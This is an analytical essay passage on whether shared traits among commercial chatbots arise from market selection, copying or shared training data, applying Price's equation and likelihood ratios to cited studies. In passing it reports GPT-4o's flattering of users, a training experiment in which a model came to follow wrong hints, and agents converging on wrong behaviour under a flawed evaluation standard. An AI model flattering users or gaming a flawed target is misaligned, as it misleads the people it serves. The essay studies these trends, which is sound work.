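A steady trend isn't enough to identify its cause either. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five earlier ones. In one version, learners preferred teachers with simple songs and copied them without bias. In another, they picked teachers at random but tended to forget the difficult parts. In a third, they preferred teachers with complicated songs but forgot so much that the songs became simpler anyway. The three graphs of song complexity look almost the same, although selection favoured simplicity only in the first version.

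The same could happen with chatbots. A flaw in a widely used training method might make answers longer every year while customers gradually switch to the developers whose answers are shortest. Someone who looked only at the length of answers would conclude that customers wanted long ones.

Price's equation predicts nothing, but it identifies the covariance between a trait and growth as what someone must measure to show selection. Critics have compared the equation to the footballers' joke that a team will win by scoring more goals than its opponents. Gardner replies that a child learning football needs to know exactly this.

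### Where selection could act

That measurement requires deciding what is growing. Philosophers of biology distinguish replicators, the things that get copied, such as genes, from interactors, the things that survive or fail in their environment, such as individual deer (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Units and Levels of Selection*). In AI, customers interact with a product such as ChatGPT, but OpenAI may carry over data, code or a training method to the next model.

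Selection among developers is the closest match to Alchian's argument about firms, but there are so few leading developers that chance could easily determine which ones succeed.

Selection could also act on released models. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats whole trained models and their lineages as the population under selection, because developers copy, modify, distil or abandon them. At this level, OpenAI selected against GPT-4o when it withdrew the model, even though the model's most devoted customers wanted to keep it.

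*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) instead treats each running instance of a model as an individual, so a popular model has a larger population. By this count, GPT-4o's population collapsed in August 2025, when OpenAI moved ChatGPT's users to GPT-5. Price's equation would show strong selection against whatever traits distinguished GPT-4o from GPT-5. But the equation does not show who made the choice, which in this case was OpenAI, so evidence of selection among models is not necessarily evidence of selection by the market.

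Competition is probably strongest among candidate versions within a single developer. Examples include Meta's private entries in a public ranking and OpenAI's choice of HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o. Most candidates are never released, and users' votes or return visits can help determine which one is. An equation for developers' market shares would count all of this as change within a developer. Two people could therefore agree on what happened with HH but disagree about whether selection caused it, if one means selection among versions and the other means selection among companies.

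*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) treats a model's possible answers as a population in which training makes some answers more common, and shows that Price's equation applies. In a toy experiment with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, training rewarded only the quality of an answer. An unrewarded trait still became more common when it was positively correlated with quality, and rarer when the correlation was negative. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer also trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic problems that came with hints, rewarding it only for correct answers. The equation's estimates closely tracked changes in the model's tendency to follow wrong hints.

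*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* compares the training of a single model to the development of one organism, so it would not count such training as evolution. Whether or not it counts as evolution, rival developers that use similar rewards could end up with the same unintended trait in their models, even if no customer ever chose it. At every level, a trait can covary with success without causing it. For example, GPT-4o's flattery came along with better coding.

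Developers who test candidate models against the same flawed target can also converge on something customers don't want. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows mathematically that an AI agent that evaluates its improvements by the wrong standard reaches the wrong behaviour faster if it tries more variants. Selection by real outcomes can eventually correct the error, but this might take a long time if companies all tune their models to one public ranking.

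### How much a similarity proves

One way to weigh a similarity is to compare how probable it would be under each explanation. The similarity favours the explanation that makes it more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry* (Sober and Steel, 2015) applies this method to species.

Suppose, for simplicity, that either market selection or copying, but not both, made two rival models good at coding, and that someone initially considers the two explanations equally likely. The similarity might have a probability of 0.9 under selection, because customers pay for coding, and 0.85 under copying. Observing it would raise the probability of selection from 50% to only about 51.4%, because the ratio of the two probabilities is about 1.06.

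Now suppose the two models share a useless quirk, such as the same invented place name in their stories. If the probability of this is 0.01 under selection and 0.2 under copying, the ratio is 20 to 1, and the probability of copying rises from 50% to about 95%. All four probabilities are invented, but the contrast would remain even if they changed substantially.

Ten weak similarities may not add up to strong evidence. If they were independent, ten observations like the coding one would raise the probability of selection to about 64%. But skill at coding, mathematics and tool use may all come from the same training method. In that case the similarities would not be independent, and Galton's problem would apply to traits as well as to developers.

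Darwin had a similar idea. He wrote that adaptive traits, however important to the animal, are "almost valueless" for working out its ancestry. Sober and Steel make this precise. Let p be the probability that a species has a trait whether or not it shares an ancestor with the other. If the common ancestor was recent, the ratio in favour of common ancestry is about 1/p. A trait that 90% of species would have anyway gives a ratio of only 1.1, while a trait that 1% would have gives a ratio of 100. For an older ancestor, their simplest model gives:

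ratio = 1 + ((1 − p)/p)e^(−2rt)

where t is the time since the ancestor and r is the rate at which the trait changes. With p at 0.01, the ratio falls from 100 to about 14 by the time rt reaches 1. Retraining could erase the evidence of copying in a similar way, so a quirk that two models have shared for years is harder to interpret than one that has just appeared in both.

In these models, shared traits that selection opposes are the best evidence of common ancestry, neutral traits are the next best, and traits that selection is spreading are the weakest. But Sober and Steel think Darwin went too far. The genetic code is vital to living things, yet the fact that nearly all of them share it is strong evidence of common ancestry. Selection can preserve a trait once it is established, which also preserves the evidence. The Model Context Protocol is similar. It is useful and would be hard to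 replace, but developers could have built many other protocols that worked, so it would be very surprising if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each invented the same one.

Shared quirks can also mislead researchers about their cause. Anyone who compares thousands of odd habits will find some that match by chance, so researchers should predict a particular match before searching for it. A quirk can also be a side effect of something buyers like, as the hitchhiking experiments suggest. Finally, a developer may copy a rival's manner and then keep it because customers approve, in which case both copying and selection explain the similarity.

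### Observations that could separate the explanations

The table gives five observations that would distinguish the three views better than similarity alone.

| Observation | If market selection is the main cause | If shared inputs and copying are | If the data and the task are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless quirks shared by rivals | Rare, except as side effects of traits buyers like | Common, especially where one developer had access to another's outputs | Common only if human writing favours them |
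| Timing after a rival's release | The trait spreads as the rival gains customers | The trait spreads soon after release, even if the rival gains nobody | No connection with the release |
| Models built without commercial pressure, such as Olmo | They lack traits that only sales reward | They have the traits if they share data or teachers | They have the traits anyway |
| Traits users like but developers suppress | Suppression loses customers, and the trait returns | The trait stays away unless it re-enters through data or imitation | Suppression is difficult if base models favour the trait |
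| Exit of developers | Those without the trait fail more often | Failure is unrelated to the trait | Failure is unrelated to the trait |

The first observation has the most evidence. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) found that models from three companies had memorised much the same passages from copyrighted books, with correlations of at least 0.90 in how much of each book they could reproduce. Memorising the same passages as a rival's model has no obvious appeal to customers and exposes a company to lawsuits, so this is strong evidence that the companies trained on overlapping text. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) found that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek made similar errors about the world's writing systems, with rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.98. Customer demand is unlikely to explain these shared errors either.

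Shared errors can also come from human writing in general. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had a correlation of 0.77. The models guessed too high or too low on much the same topics as people had before ChatGPT existed. Those people can't have learned their biases from chatbots, so human text is a more likely source than copying between developers.

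Agents' choices about optional tools may reveal more specific links between models. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on customer-service tasks. Every agent that cancels a flight has to use the cancellation tool, but only some look up the reservation first. The researchers counted a tool as optional if some successful models used it and others didn't, then measured how often each model made the same choice as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reasoning version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 matched Sonnet 4.5 82.6% of the time, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.1, also from Anthropic (81.0%), and well above GPT-5 (71.3%).

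This fits the allegation that Moonshot distilled Claude, but the version of Kimi K2 without long reasoning agreed only 70.2% of the time. An optional check may also be useful to customers, so it is not purely a quirk. Yang and colleagues provide more persuasive evidence from a controlled experiment in which they trained a student model on a known teacher. On their combined measure of tool-use habits, the student became more like its teacher and less like an unrelated model, whereas on older measures it became more like both. This method could trace many more similarities to a source if it were applied to successive releases and checked against developers' records of their fine-tuning data.

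The best evidence on timing is again about agent features. Most reached all three large American developers within six months, which looks more like learning than like one company replacing another. Lo and Zhao show that selection alone can take arbitrarily long to spread a behaviour that few individuals have at first, whereas individuals that learn and pass on what they learned don't have to wait for those few to multiply. There is no comparable record for personas and failure modes. To build one, researchers would need to put the same prompts to every dated version of every major model. They would also need to know when each developer began work on a change, since two companies may have started before either released anything.

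Models built without commercial pressure share many traits with commercial ones. Olmo, for example, gives many of the same one-word answers, but it also learned from other companies' models. Older research models avoid most of this contamination. *GPT as a Monte Carlo Language Tree* (2025) found that different models trained on one public dataset predicted words in very similar patterns. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) trained models of three designs on web text collected before ChatGPT. All went through the same phases as their predictions came to reflect longer and longer runs of words.

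Neither study involved customers, so models can clearly develop basic similarities in prediction without market selection. But predicting words is very different from having an assistant's manner, so the same may not be true of manner. A decisive test would be to pretrain a model on text from before ChatGPT, fine-tune it on answers from people who had never used a chatbot, and see whether it still became methodical, favoured oaks and flattered its users.

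Evidence about suppressed traits comes mostly from GPT-4o. OpenAI made its default model less flattering, users protested, and the company added friendlier options but still retired GPT-4o. ChatGPT lost market share over the same months, but it also faced stronger competitors, so the loss can't be attributed to its manner. A year-long A/B test that varied only the model's warmth could settle whether manner affects market share, but several companies would have to run it, because customers who chose Claude may have different tastes from those who chose ChatGPT.

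Developers' exits from the market are the least studied. The six developers in Parikh's comparison over time were all still releasing models in 2026, so the comparison shows changes only among survivors. At least one company whose chatbot had a distinctive persona did exit. Inflection AI promoted its chatbot, Pi, as kind and supportive, but in March 2024 Microsoft hired most of its staff, and Inflection turned to business customers. The cost of training new models may have mattered more than Pi's manner, and one case can't show a pattern. Researchers would need archived models and financial records from many failed developers to find out whether those developers' models had less of any trait that the survivors' models now share.
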